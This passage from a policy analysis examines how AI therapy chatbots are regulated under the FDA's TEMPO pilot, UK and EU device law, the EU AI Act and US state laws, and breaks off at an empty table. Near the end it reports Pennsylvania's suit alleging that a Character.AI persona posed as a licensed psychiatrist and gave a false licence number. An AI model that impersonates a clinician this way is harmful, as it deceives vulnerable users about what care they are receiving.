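In return, the maker collects data on how patients do and shares them with the FDA. It also proposes targets, a plan for analysing the results and a schedule for reporting injuries and new risks, perhaps every six months. The FDA expects the maker to apply for authorisation eventually, but its *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* stresses that selection does not mean the application will succeed. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital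 Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

By late August 2026, the FDA had selected four companies.

| Company | Product | Intended patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | A glucose-monitoring programme with AI-generated insights | People with diabetes or related risks |
| Cadence | Software that helps clinicians adjust blood-pressure medicine | Adults with high blood pressure |
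| SonderMind | A phone app used alongside therapy or medication | Adults with moderate depression or anxiety |
| Limbic | Unpacked, an AI voice agent that delivers CBT by telephone | Medicare patients with depression or anxiety |

MedTech Dive confirms Limbic's selection. Patients speak with Unpacked in scheduled 20-minute calls and can also call it at any hour for a check-in. Clinicians at Limbic's own care provider review the sessions, receive alerts and can take over. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder, and frail patients over 80.

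Giese considers the likely harm from Unpacked's errors limited because of these exclusions. That seems optimistic, since someone with depression can become suicidal after joining. In the Nature Medicine study, Limbic's detector for messages about suicide or abuse had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of risky messages a detector finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss 31% of risky messages, and 31% of its alerts would be false. The share of people in danger who go unnoticed may be far lower than 31%, because a person in crisis usually gives more than one sign and the clinicians provide another check. But the service's safety still depends heavily on those clinicians.

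Consent is another weak point. Companies can ask the FDA not to enforce its research rules on informed consent and independent ethics review. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that care providers must instead obtain enhanced consent, which includes telling patients about the device's place in the pilot. This is much better than what Koko's users received. But if the provider belongs to the maker, as Limbic's does, the organisation that explains the risks also benefits when the patient agrees. An independent review of the consent wording would cost little.

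The pilot's data may also make the products look more effective than they are. The FDA asks for performance targets but does not list a comparison group among its requirements. In the Therabot trial, depression scores fell even among people on the waiting list, so if Unpacked's patients improve by five points, that figure alone will not show how much of the improvement was due to the calls.

### Less proof before release, more monitoring after

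TEMPO applies an idea that the FDA is considering for generative devices more widely, which is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if the maker monitors the product more closely after release. The idea became one of the main points of dispute in published responses to the discussion paper, which was open for comment until 19 October 2026.

Innolitics, which has lobbied for the change, argues that a trial tests one version of a product on one group of people, months before it goes on sale. Monitoring covers the product that people use. Delaying some of the cost until a company has revenue could also help smaller firms survive. Innolitics sells its services to such firms, but Woebot's experience suggests that the problem is real.

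Critics had already objected at the 2025 hearing. According to the FDA's minutes, Michael Abrams of Public Citizen said that makers should study how a model's behaviour drifts before releasing it, and that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Diana Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed FDA could keep up with constantly changing products. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also thinks the new controls may require new legal powers.

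Whether the trade makes sense depends on what is uncertain. Monitoring is good at catching common faults that appear after an update. If a chatbot went from mishandling 2% of crises to 6%, a test of 1,000 scripted crisis conversations would show about 60 failures instead of 20, a difference far too large to be chance.

Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous reply in every 10,000 conversations and holds a million conversations a month. If clinicians read a random sample of 500 each month, the chance that they see even one of the 100 dangerous replies is:

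1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

After a year, they would have read 6,000 conversations, with only a 45% chance of having seen a dangerous reply, although about 1,200 would have reached users. They would need to read about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. Software could read every conversation, and Limbic has already used an LLM to score nearly 20,000 for the quality of therapy. But the maker would then have to show how many dangerous replies the software misses, by having people check conversations it passed as safe.

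Even so, the FDA should accept some uncertainty about rare harms, because no affordable trial could remove it. But it should require companies to test how a chatbot responds to a plainly suicidal message before the first patient uses it, since they can do so cheaply. It should also require evidence that the treatment works before a product goes on sale. After that, the company has little reason to run a trial that might show the product doesn't help, and ordinary monitoring has no comparison group.

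When a chatbot is updated, its maker could randomly assign consenting patients to the new version or the old one for a few weeks. This would show whether the update made treatment better or worse, but not whether either version was better than a workbook.

Someone other than the maker also needs to check the results. Jacobson suggested that developers test their own products while the FDA audits the testing, which would be realistic for an agency with limited staff. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT proposed that companies let outside researchers test their products with simulated crises, without using any patient's messages. Doing both would be better than relying on the maker's reports alone.

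The FDA would also have to decide beforehand what happens when a product fails. It could require a maker to return to the previous model version within a day if the new one misses more crises than the agreed limit allows. If the supplier has already retired that version, the maker should stop using the chatbot for treatment until a replacement passes, and have clinicians ready to take over its patients' care.

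## Limbic: medical-device and AI law in the UK and the EU

Limbic, the London company whose telephone therapist is in the FDA's pilot, also supplies two chatbots to NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression. One helps people refer themselves for treatment, and the other takes patients through CBT exercises. In Great Britain, the referral chatbot needs certification from an independent body but the CBT chatbot does not. Under EU law both would probably need it, and from August 2028 needing it will also make a chatbot a high-risk system under the AI Act.

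### Two chatbots in two device classes

British and EU law both sort medical devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. A manufacturer can certify its own Class I device, but must register it with the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), monitor it after release and report harm. Gardiner and Mutebi explain that an independent Approved Body must certify devices in Class IIa and above.

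The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) gives the medical-device classes of Limbic's referral chatbot and its main rival. Limbic's own listing for NHS buyers, *Limbic Care* on the Digital Marketplace, gives the class of its CBT chatbot.

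| Product | What it does | Class in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Limbic Access | Checks eligibility, collects symptom scores and suggests which disorder a person may have | IIa |
| Wysa Digital Referral Assistant | Checks eligibility and collects symptom scores | I |
| Limbic Care | Takes patients through CBT exercises while they wait or between sessions | I |

Limbic Access was in Class I in 2021, according to PharmiWeb (2021). Limbic announced the move to Class IIa in January 2023. Carrington (2023), in *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*, claimed on the company's behalf that Limbic Access could predict mental disorders with 93% accuracy. That function probably explains the higher class. Software that only adds up questionnaire answers leaves the diagnosis to a clinician, but if software that predicts disorders suggests social anxiety when the patient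 has depression, and a busy clinician relies on it, the patient may start the wrong treatment.

### What Limbic's own studies found

Limbic's employees wrote most of the published evidence on both products. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (2023), by Habicht, Viswanathan and other Limbic employees, compared 14 services that introduced Limbic Access with 14 similar services that used ordinary web forms. It covered about 129,400 patients in the three months before and after each launch. Referrals rose by 15% with the chatbot and 6% without it.

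*An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), an independent commentary, cites published figures showing that referrals rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people. Both groups often struggle to get care. The 179% rise is probably from a small starting number.

A service that had received 1,000 referrals in a quarter would get about 1,150 with the chatbot, compared with 1,060 if its referrals grew at the same rate as those of services without it. If it hired no more therapists, the extra 90 people would mostly lengthen the queue. Sin raises this concern, asking "But to what end?", because the study did not follow patients after referral. The services also chose whether to buy the chatbot, and those keen to attract patients may have tried other ways to reach them.

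The main NHS evidence for Limbic Care is *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (2025), an observational study led by a Limbic researcher. It followed 244 patients in group CBT at five services. All could use the app, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. The 150 who chose it attended about two more sessions than the 94 who used worksheets. Their dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower, and their recovery rate was 25 points higher. Recovery means starting with symptoms above the clinical threshold and finishing below it.

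These differences are large, but people who download a therapy app may already be more committed to therapy. Clinicians offered the app in the first group session, so anyone who missed that session may have been less likely to use it and more likely to drop out. Patients in the study who completed more exercises in the app also had better results, but a patient who leaves therapy in week two has had little time to complete any. By week six, only 19% of app users were still working through the material.

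In Limbic's randomised trial against a workbook, symptoms fell equally in both groups. The trial's participants were in the United States and, unlike the NHS patients, had no group therapy alongside the app, so the app might have helped the NHS patients in a way it did not help the trial's participants. But the simplest explanation for the NHS result is that the patients who chose the app differed from those who didn't. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports a 52% recovery rate among users with the most exposure to Limbic's clinical software and 33% among those with less, but these groups may also have differed in who chose to use the software more.

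Limbic Care had reached more than 55,000 NHS patients by June 2026, according to Limbic (2026). With so many patients, Limbic and the NHS could settle the question by randomly assigning some therapy groups to the app and others to worksheets.

### How the MHRA decides what is a device

In February 2025 the MHRA published *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance developed with NICE on mental-health software. A maker must answer two questions, and the software is a medical device only if both answers are yes.

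The first is whether the software has a medical purpose. To have one, it must perform a clinical task, such as treatment, screening, tracking or prevention, for a clinical condition or symptom. Severity matters at this stage. An app for poor sleep has a medical purpose if its users may include people with insomnia disorder, but not if the maker offers it only to people whose problem is too mild to diagnose. An app that reduces stress in people with epilepsy also has a medical purpose, even if the stress is mild, because the maker aims it at people with a diagnosed condition.

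Even if an app carries a disclaimer, the MHRA will infer a medical purpose if advertising points to one, if the NHS uses or recommends the app, or if the app includes a standard questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 and lets people keep using it whatever they score. In one of the MHRA's examples, a website promises only better wellbeing, but family doctors regularly recommend the app to patients with moderate depression. The maker must either treat the app as a medical device or make sure that doctors stop recommending it.

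This goes further than the FDA's policy on wellness products, and it helps explain why Slingshot withdrew Ash from the UK. Slingshot had launched Ash as "designed for therapy", so it would have struggled to convince the MHRA that the chatbot was meant only for people with everyday stress.

The second question is whether the software does enough to count as a device. Interactive or personalised replies are enough, and so is any use of AI. The guidance lists an "AI coach / companion / therapist" as an example of high functionality. Storing a diary entry or showing a fixed lesson, much as a digital book would, is not enough. A calculation that users can easily check is not enough either, but the maker needs studies showing that typical users can spot a wrong score.

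Many rule-based chatbots would also meet this second test because they tailor their replies to the user, so replacing an LLM with a script would not necessarily take a product outside device law. The distinction is between a conversation and a document, so the app in Limbic's trial would be a device, but the workbook with the same exercises would not.

### Why diagnosis ranks above treatment

Great Britain classifies software that counts as a medical device under rules inherited from a 1993 EU directive. Rule 9 puts therapeutic devices in Class IIa or higher if they deliver energy to the body, as a brain stimulator does. Rule 10 does the same for devices that allow direct diagnosis. Rule 12 puts all remaining active devices in Class I, and software counts as an active device.

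A chatbot can treat depression and still be in Class I, because a conversation delivers no energy. But if it gives clinicians a probability that a patient has depression, and they rely on it, it belongs in Class IIa. A maker that believes clinicians do not rely on the output must produce evidence of this before selling the product as Class I, and must keep checking afterwards. The MHRA suggests that it could help if the software prompted clinicians to say what else they considered and flagged when they had overruled it.

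For LLM products, this order is hard to defend. In NHS Talking Therapies, a clinician assesses patients after the referral chatbot has questioned them and can correct its wrong suggestions. A harmful reply from a therapy chatbot may hurt the user before anyone else sees it. In the NHS study, clinicians reduced this danger by assigning Limbic Care's exercises and remaining responsible for treatment, but the classification rules would still put many therapy chatbots without such supervision in Class I.

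A company's benefit from this is limited because EU device law applies in Northern Ireland. Many app stores treat the UK as a single market, so the MHRA tells makers who sell through them to comply with both sets of rules. A consumer therapy app in such a store may therefore need the stricter EU certification even if nearly all its users live in England.

The British rules may also change, because the MHRA is still developing the legal text on software classes for a new device regime. According to the MHRA's project page, *Digital mental health technology*, the project's second phase began in May 2026 and will run until autumn 2028, with a focus on proportionate regulation. A July 2026 revision of the guidance did not change the tests, but reworded one example about software that transcribes consultations and suggests diagnoses.

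### What NICE adds

Certification allows a company to sell a device, but NICE advises the NHS on whether the device is worth buying. In July 2025, NICE recommended that Talking Therapies services could use Limbic Access and Wysa's referral tool for three years while the companies gathered more evidence. About 40% of services were already using Limbic Access.

Under this arrangement, services pay for the chatbots from their ordinary budgets and the companies arrange funding for the research. The companies must show each year that the research is going ahead, and NICE can withdraw its support if it is not. NICE wants to know how good the collected information is, whether it changes clinicians' decisions and how much staff time it saves. It judged that the risk was low but the clinical evidence was limited.

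NICE assessed only how the chatbots collect information because, under the Talking Therapies manual, staff should not label a patient's problem until a clinician has completed a full assessment. NICE did not evaluate the disorders that Limbic Access suggests, which are the most likely reason for its higher class. A service that wants to rely on those suggestions needs other evidence.

Paying for a product before the evidence is complete resembles the FDA's pilot, but the risk here is smaller. If a referral chatbot is useless, the NHS has wasted some time and a few pounds per patient, whereas an ineffective treatment could leave patients ill for months.

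### Rule 11 and the notified body

The EU replaced its old directive with the Medical Device Regulation, which applies to devices meant to diagnose, predict, monitor, prevent or treat disease. Rule 11 of the regulation classifies software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

| What could result from a decision that uses the software | Class under Rule 11 |
|---|---|
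| Death or irreversible harm to health | III |
| Serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

Most other software is in Class I, but the MHRA expects almost all digital mental-health devices to be at least Class IIa in the EU. A maker could argue that a therapy chatbot belongs in Class I because it delivers treatment and does not inform anyone's decision about it. Regulators have good reason to resist that reading, since it would put the products that act most independently in the lowest class.

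Some chatbots could be classed above IIa. Failing to recognise a suicidal user can be fatal, so a literal reading of the rules points to Class III. The maker could reply that its product is only for mild symptoms and that clinicians supervise its use, but those limits would have to work in practice. Rule 22 also puts a therapeutic device in Class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. A chatbot that measures depression every week and adjusts its treatment in response, without a clinician, comes close to that description.

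A company whose device is in Class IIa or higher needs a certificate from a notified body, the EU's equivalent of an Approved Body. This independent organisation examines the company's quality system and technical documents, including the clinical evaluation. For that evaluation, the company plans what it has to prove and gathers data from its own trials or from research on an equivalent product. It then judges how reliable the data are, runs new studies where the data are insufficient and keeps the evaluation up to date after release.

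Limbic must also consider the alternatives to its chatbot. If it relied on its randomised trial, a notified body could fairly ask why patients should accept the risks of an LLM when a workbook did equally well.

### When a device becomes high-risk AI

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The Medical Device Regulation is one of these laws, so an AI therapy chatbot in Class IIa is high-risk, but a Class I device is not high-risk by this route.

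The Act also lists uses that are high-risk in themselves. One is judging, for a public authority, whether someone is eligible for services such as health care. If an EU country's health service used a chatbot like Limbic Access to turn away ineligible patients, the chatbot might be high-risk for this reason too.

Much of what the Act requires of high-risk systems repeats device law, including risk management, technical documentation and a quality system, so a company can combine the paperwork. Some duties go further:

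- The company must check that the data it used to train and test the system are relevant, and look for bias in them.
- The system must automatically log events, so that others can trace what went wrong.
- People must be able to oversee the system and stop it.

Human oversight is the hardest of these to provide for a chatbot that people use alone at home. A button that lets the user end the conversation would be a weak safeguard for someone in crisis. The maker would need to explain who else could notice a problem and how quickly they could act.

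A chatbot company may also know little about the data behind its foundation model. Since August 2025, the Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them. This requirement is stronger than the voluntary file the FDA is considering.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council approved amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026 (datenrecht.ch, *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, 2026), and these took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* sets out the old and new deadlines.

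| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

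During the negotiations, Parliament wanted a larger change. Its position of March 2026, described in IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, would have moved product laws to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. According to Cooley, the final text still includes medical devices among the products with the 2028 deadline. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, according to a European Parliament summary. The narrower definition will not help the maker of a therapy chatbot, because the chatbot is the whole device rather than a component of one.

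A high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline is largely exempt until its design changes significantly. This spares companies from redoing finished work, but it gives a chatbot maker a reason to launch in July 2028 and then put off major improvements, including ones that would make the product safer.

The delay matters less for medical devices than for other high-risk AI because device law already requires clinical evidence and outside checks. It does not affect a wellness chatbot outside the high-risk categories. Its maker must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and comply with the ban on harmful manipulation, but the AI Act does not require the maker to test whether the chatbot recognises a crisis.

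### The drinking coach in Britain and the EU

We can now consider the imaginary drinking coach under both systems, using the same three descriptions as for the United States. In each description, it is an LLM product for the general public.

| What the company claims | Great Britain | EU device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drink less, sleep better and live a healthier life" | Not a device, if nothing else suggests that it is for people with a disorder | Probably not a device | Not high-risk, but must disclose that it is an AI |
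| "Daily motivation for people recovering from addiction" | Device, probably Class I | Device, probably Class IIa or higher | High-risk |
| "Treats alcohol use disorder" | Device, Class I, or IIa if it also diagnoses | Device, at least Class IIa | High-risk |

The clearest difference from the United States is in the treatment of the recovery claim, which may fall under enforcement discretion there. In Britain, medical-device rules would cover an LLM app that made this claim, because the claim refers to people with a clinical condition and an LLM passes the functionality test. An app that sent everyone the same fixed message each morning would probably fail that test and fall outside the rules.

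In the EU, a notified body might well argue that the treatment claim puts the coach above Class IIa, because bad advice about withdrawal could kill a dependent drinker. In Great Britain, the same product could remain in Class I unless it also told users that they were probably dependent on alcohol. Under the MHRA's rules, even a tentative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the public uses the software without a clinician.

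Small additions to the lifestyle claim are also riskier in Britain. The FDA tolerates cautious claims about reducing the risk of a chronic condition, but the MHRA treats a claim to prevent depression as a medical purpose. It applies the same reasoning to social-media posts suggesting that a product lowers the risk. If the company advertised that drinking less may reduce the risk of depression, the coach would probably count as a medical device.

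The British test also gives the company a reason to screen its users. If the coach included a standard alcohol questionnaire and let the heaviest drinkers continue, the MHRA could infer that the coach was meant for them. To keep its wellbeing status, the company would have to stop those users from continuing and direct them to a doctor, which is also the safest option. Unfortunately, the company could avoid the problem by not asking about dependence. The MHRA would then have to look at who was actually using the product.

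### Chatbots that play a therapist

In December 2025, researchers at TU Dresden and their colleagues published two articles about LLMs that play human characters. Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health* summarises their argument. A few instructions can turn a general model into a personal, humanlike companion, and vulnerable people may become strongly attached to it. Some of these chatbots give therapy-like guidance or even pose as licensed clinicians without being approved for that role. The researchers conclude that LLMs that act as therapists should be regulated as medical devices. They do not think the AI Act's requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI is enough protection.

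One reply is that a general tool has no medical purpose. The Dresden researchers accept that ChatGPT and Gemini are not designed as therapeutic tools. If any customer could turn a product into a medical device by using it as one, its maker would need a clinical evaluation for every use people might invent.

This reply works well when one person privately asks ChatGPT to act as a therapist, but it is much weaker when a companion platform offers the public a ready-made character called "Psychologist". Users learn what the character is for from its name and description, much as they would from a label, and under EU law labels and promotional material help determine a product's purpose. Regulators could test this argument on such characters under the existing rules, without first deciding what to do about general assistants.

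The researchers also propose safeguards for general-purpose models. An LLM should state that it is not an approved mental-health tool, never pose as a therapist, and recognise when a user needs professional help. Companies should verify users' ages and assess the risks before release, and anyone should be able to check a chatbot's safety using free public tests. These proposals are sensible, and most could apply whether or not the product is classed as a medical device.

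Two of the proposals are more doubtful. One would limit general chatbots to basic, non-medical information, which might stop an assistant from warning a heavy drinker about the danger of stopping suddenly. The other is a "Guardian Angel", an independent AI that would watch for dangerous patterns in conversations and step in. It might catch a crisis that the chatbot missed, but it would have to read everything the user said, so it would need at least the same limits on access and storage as human safety staff.

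### Who the manufacturer is

Choy Flannigan (2026) explains in *AI and mental health services* how Australian regulators assign responsibility for LLMs with a medical purpose. A developer that adapts an LLM, builds on it or incorporates it into a product counts as the manufacturer and is responsible for meeting the rules. The developer needs evidence about the model's design, training data and testing, and the regulator will not accept the model being a black box as an excuse. Australia has long excluded some digital mental-health tools from device rules, but its regulator concluded in July 2025 that this exclusion was no longer appropriate and needed urgent review.

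British and EU law both generally treat whoever sells a device under their own name as its manufacturer. Limbic is therefore the manufacturer of Limbic Care, even though OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the replies in the NHS study. Liability law separately determines who must compensate an injured patient.

The AI Act also places a provider's duties on a customer that makes a general AI system high-risk by giving it a new purpose. A private clinic that set up a general chatbot to treat its patients' depression could take on these duties, perhaps without realising it. The rule is fair because the clinic chose the purpose, but few clinics could test an LLM properly.

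Therapist characters created by users are the hardest case. Someone who writes a character as a hobby is not a medical-device company, and the platform can say it did not write the character. If both escape responsibility, nobody has to test a product that thousands of people may confide in. The platform should count as the manufacturer once it promotes such a character to the public, because it controls the underlying model and can withdraw the character.

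## Illinois and the US state laws on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois made it illegal to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state used professional licensing rather than medical-device law to do this. Several other states have since passed laws that the press also calls bans, although some restrict only what a company may claim about its chatbot. California's legislature passed a bill of the same kind in August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

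### What Illinois prohibits

Most of the difficulty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* comes from its definition of therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". "Improve" is much broader than "treat", because a person can improve their mental health without having a disorder. An app for everyday stress can therefore meet this definition even if the FDA considers it a wellness product and British device law does not cover it.

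The definition, read literally, would also cover a meditation teacher, since the ban applies to individuals as well as companies. A court would probably interpret "improve" in light of the words next to it and ask whether the service resembles a licensed therapist's work. Until a court rules on this, companies can't be sure which services the ban covers.

The Illinois Act's central provision bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act makes no exception for free services, users who agree to be treated by software, or products the FDA has authorised.

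Separate rules bind the professionals, who include psychologists, social workers, counsellors and certified alcohol and drug counsellors.

| What a licensed therapist might use AI for | Whether Illinois allows it |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, reminders and billing | Yes |
| Writing notes from a recorded session | Yes, if the client has agreed in writing |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Yes, if the therapist reviews and approves it |
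| Talking with a client about their anxiety between sessions | No |
| Detecting a client's emotions or mental state | No, even if the therapist reviews the result |

If a session is recorded or transcribed, the therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent. This is a much better standard than the click on "I agree" that many apps rely on, but it covers only recording and transcription.

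The rules in the last two rows of the table cause the most trouble. NHS clinicians assign Limbic Care's exercises to patients between group sessions. An Illinois psychologist who did the same with an LLM chatbot would be letting AI hold a therapeutic conversation, which the law prohibits. The ban on detecting mental states might also stop a clinic from using software that alerts staff to suicidal messages, as Therabot's classifier did. The text makes no exception for safety, though legislators were presumably thinking of programs said to read emotions from a face or voice.

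The Act also excludes physicians from its list of licensed professionals. The legislature presumably meant to leave physicians to medical law, since a literal reading would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all. If so, a psychiatrist may have more freedom to use a chatbot than a psychologist does.

Three kinds of help are exempt. Religious counselling has to come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support from people with experience of mental illness or addiction, so a chatbot cannot qualify as either. The third exemption covers self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". A CBT workbook clearly fits, but it is less clear that a chatbot with the same exercises does, because a program that answers the user is more like a service than a book. The argument for exemption is stronger for a rule-based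 chatbot, since people wrote all of its text beforehand.

After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. The Act does not define a violation. A company with 5,000 users in Illinois risks $50 million if each user counts as a violation, but only $10,000 if the product counts as one, which a well-funded firm could treat as a business expense. The Act gives injured users no right to sue.

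### What the other states' laws prohibit

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Other counts differ because a "ban" can apply to a product, a clinician's use of it or wording in an advertisement.

| Law | Can a company offer an AI therapy chatbot to the public? | Main restrictions on the company |
|---|---|---|
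| Illinois Public Act 104-0054 (2025) | No, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy | It may not advertise or offer therapy by AI |
| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | No, if it programmed the chatbot specifically to do what would be professional mental-health care if a person did it | It may not claim or imply that the chatbot provides such care or is a therapist |
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Yes | It must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements |
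| Tennessee Public Chapter 647 (2026) | Yes | It may not advertise that an AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental-health professional |

Nevada's rule on claims covers the chatbot's name and persona as well as the company's advertising, so calling a character "Dr Calm, your counsellor" could break it. The rule on programming covers what the software does, whatever the company calls it. The words "specifically programmed" exclude a general assistant that can imitate a therapist but was not built to be one. Nevada also restricts how therapists use AI with patients, much as Illinois does, but its maximum penalty is higher, at $15,000 per violation.

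Tennessee's law restricts only advertising. A company there could keep selling the same software if it replaced "AI therapist" with "AI companion for hard days" in its advertisements. In the ordinary sense of the word, Tennessee has not banned therapy chatbots, and Ruder's count of seven states with bans would fall to six.

The 2026 laws of Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont seem closer to Illinois's because they restrict the use of AI in treatment itself. A company that wants to sell an app in those states needs to check whether each restriction applies to clinicians who use the app, companies that sell it, or both.

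### Utah's alternative

Utah allows AI therapy under certain conditions. Its law covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the company presents them as able to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe they can. It does not cover tools that only deliver scripted material, such as guided meditations.

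The chatbot must identify itself as an AI before a new user starts, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The company may advertise during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses who paid for it. It may not choose advertisements based on what a user types, so mentioning insomnia should not prompt an offer for sleeping tablets. Each violation can cost the company up to $2,500.

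Utah also gives companies a defence against accusations of practising therapy without a licence if they have written a safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. The policy must describe the chatbot's purpose and limits, how licensed therapists took part in developing it, and how the company tests it and responds to users in danger.

One condition requires the company to test that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than a licensed therapist would. This is very demanding because nobody has a reliable figure for how often therapists seriously harm their clients, and test conversations cannot rule out rare harms. Companies will therefore have to rely on tests of particular dangers, such as whether the chatbot misses a suicidal message that therapists would notice.

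Filing a policy also doesn't mean that Utah has approved it, so the state might discover only after an injury that the company's tests were poor. But unlike Tennessee's law, the arrangement gives the state a written promise to judge the company against and gives the company a reason to employ therapists.

### California's veto and what became law

California's psychologists, family therapists and behavioural-health providers backed Senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 903. Padilla wanted to let AI do administrative work and support clinicians, but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set*). The Senate approved the final version 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1 (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB903*).

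According to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), the bill would have allowed anyone providing psychotherapy to use AI only for administrative or supplementary support. It would also have banned advertising psychotherapy delivered by a companion chatbot. AI could have made therapeutic decisions or detected mental states only if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result, whereas Illinois bans such detection outright. Patients would have had to consent before AI recorded a session or screened them for treatment.

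Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the restrictions were too broad, particularly the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results. He invited the legislature to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgement. The California Medical Association and California Hospital Association had opposed an earlier version unless the legislature amended it (*SB 903 (Padilla)*, 2026).

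The objection has some force. If a clinic used software to screen 500 people a week and a therapist spent two minutes approving each result, the approvals would take almost 17 hours a week, enough time to see perhaps a dozen or more patients. This would be a poor use of scarce staff if the software only added up a questionnaire. Approval would be much more worthwhile if the software could turn people away, because anyone it wrongly rejects may never see a clinician who could correct the mistake. A narrower bill could require approval only before a rejection.

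The reported objection also has little to do with the bill's best-known target, chatbots that offer therapy to the public. Newsom could have supported the provisions on those chatbots and still vetoed the whole bill, because a California governor cannot strike single provisions from an ordinary bill.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979 (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1979*, 2026). From January 2027, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices may not let AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. They must also take reasonable steps to let clinicians use their own judgement when they receive advice from software. Licensing boards can ask a court to stop violations that amount to unlicensed practice.

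These rules do not apply to a company that sells a chatbot directly to consumers, but another part of AB 1979 does. Under that part, a business that offers a health care chatbot for diagnosing, treating or managing a medical condition counts as a health care provider for the purposes of California's medical confidentiality law. It may not sell medical information or use it for marketing, with some exceptions. California already applied the same rule to digital mental-health services, so the change probably matters most for chatbots for physical conditions, such as a diabetes coach.

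California also has AB 489, which since January 2026 has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is providing the care. Without SB 903, a company in California can still offer a chatbot for emotional support, but it cannot call the chatbot a psychologist, and it must keep the conversations confidential if they fall under the medical privacy rules.

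### Pennsylvania's suit and enforcement so far

In May 2026 Pennsylvania used its existing rules on medical practice to sue the maker of Character.AI. According to the state's complaint, an investigator talked with a character called Emilie, which claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. The state asked a court to stop the company's characters from presenting themselves as licensed professionals.

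The company responded publicly that users create the characters, that the characters are fictional, and that every chat carries a disclaimer. This defence is reasonable for a character such as a pirate or a wizard, but weak for one that supplies a licence number when a user asks whether it is qualified. That user is trying to find out what is real, and a disclaimer at the top of the screen does not correct a specific false answer in the chat.

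It is harder to establish who was practising medicine, because Emilie is a chatbot and no employee wrote the false number. Pennsylvania has to persuade the court that a company can practise medicine without a licence through software whose replies it did not choose. If the state succeeds, other states could use their existing licensing laws against chatbots.

No court appears to have settled that question, and the company has since gone bankrupt. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but a state can generally continue a case that enforces its health and safety laws. It cannot use that case to collect money. If the app is sold as proposed, an order against the present company will be less useful unless it also binds the buyer.

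The newer laws have had less visible enforcement. Illinois does not seem to have announced a penalty that would show how it counts violations or where it draws the line between coaching and therapy. The Act has still changed which apps people can use. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Slingshot had blocked Ash in Illinois and told users there that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Other companies waited for more clarity. Careful companies may therefore leave a state without being fined, while careless ones keep operating there until someone complains.

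### Where coaching ends and therapy begins

The table applies each law to two hypothetical LLM products, a stress coach and a stop-smoking coach. Neither company uses the word "therapy" or employs therapists to conduct the conversations. The table gives a likely reading of each law, since no court has applied them to products like these.

| What the chatbot does | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
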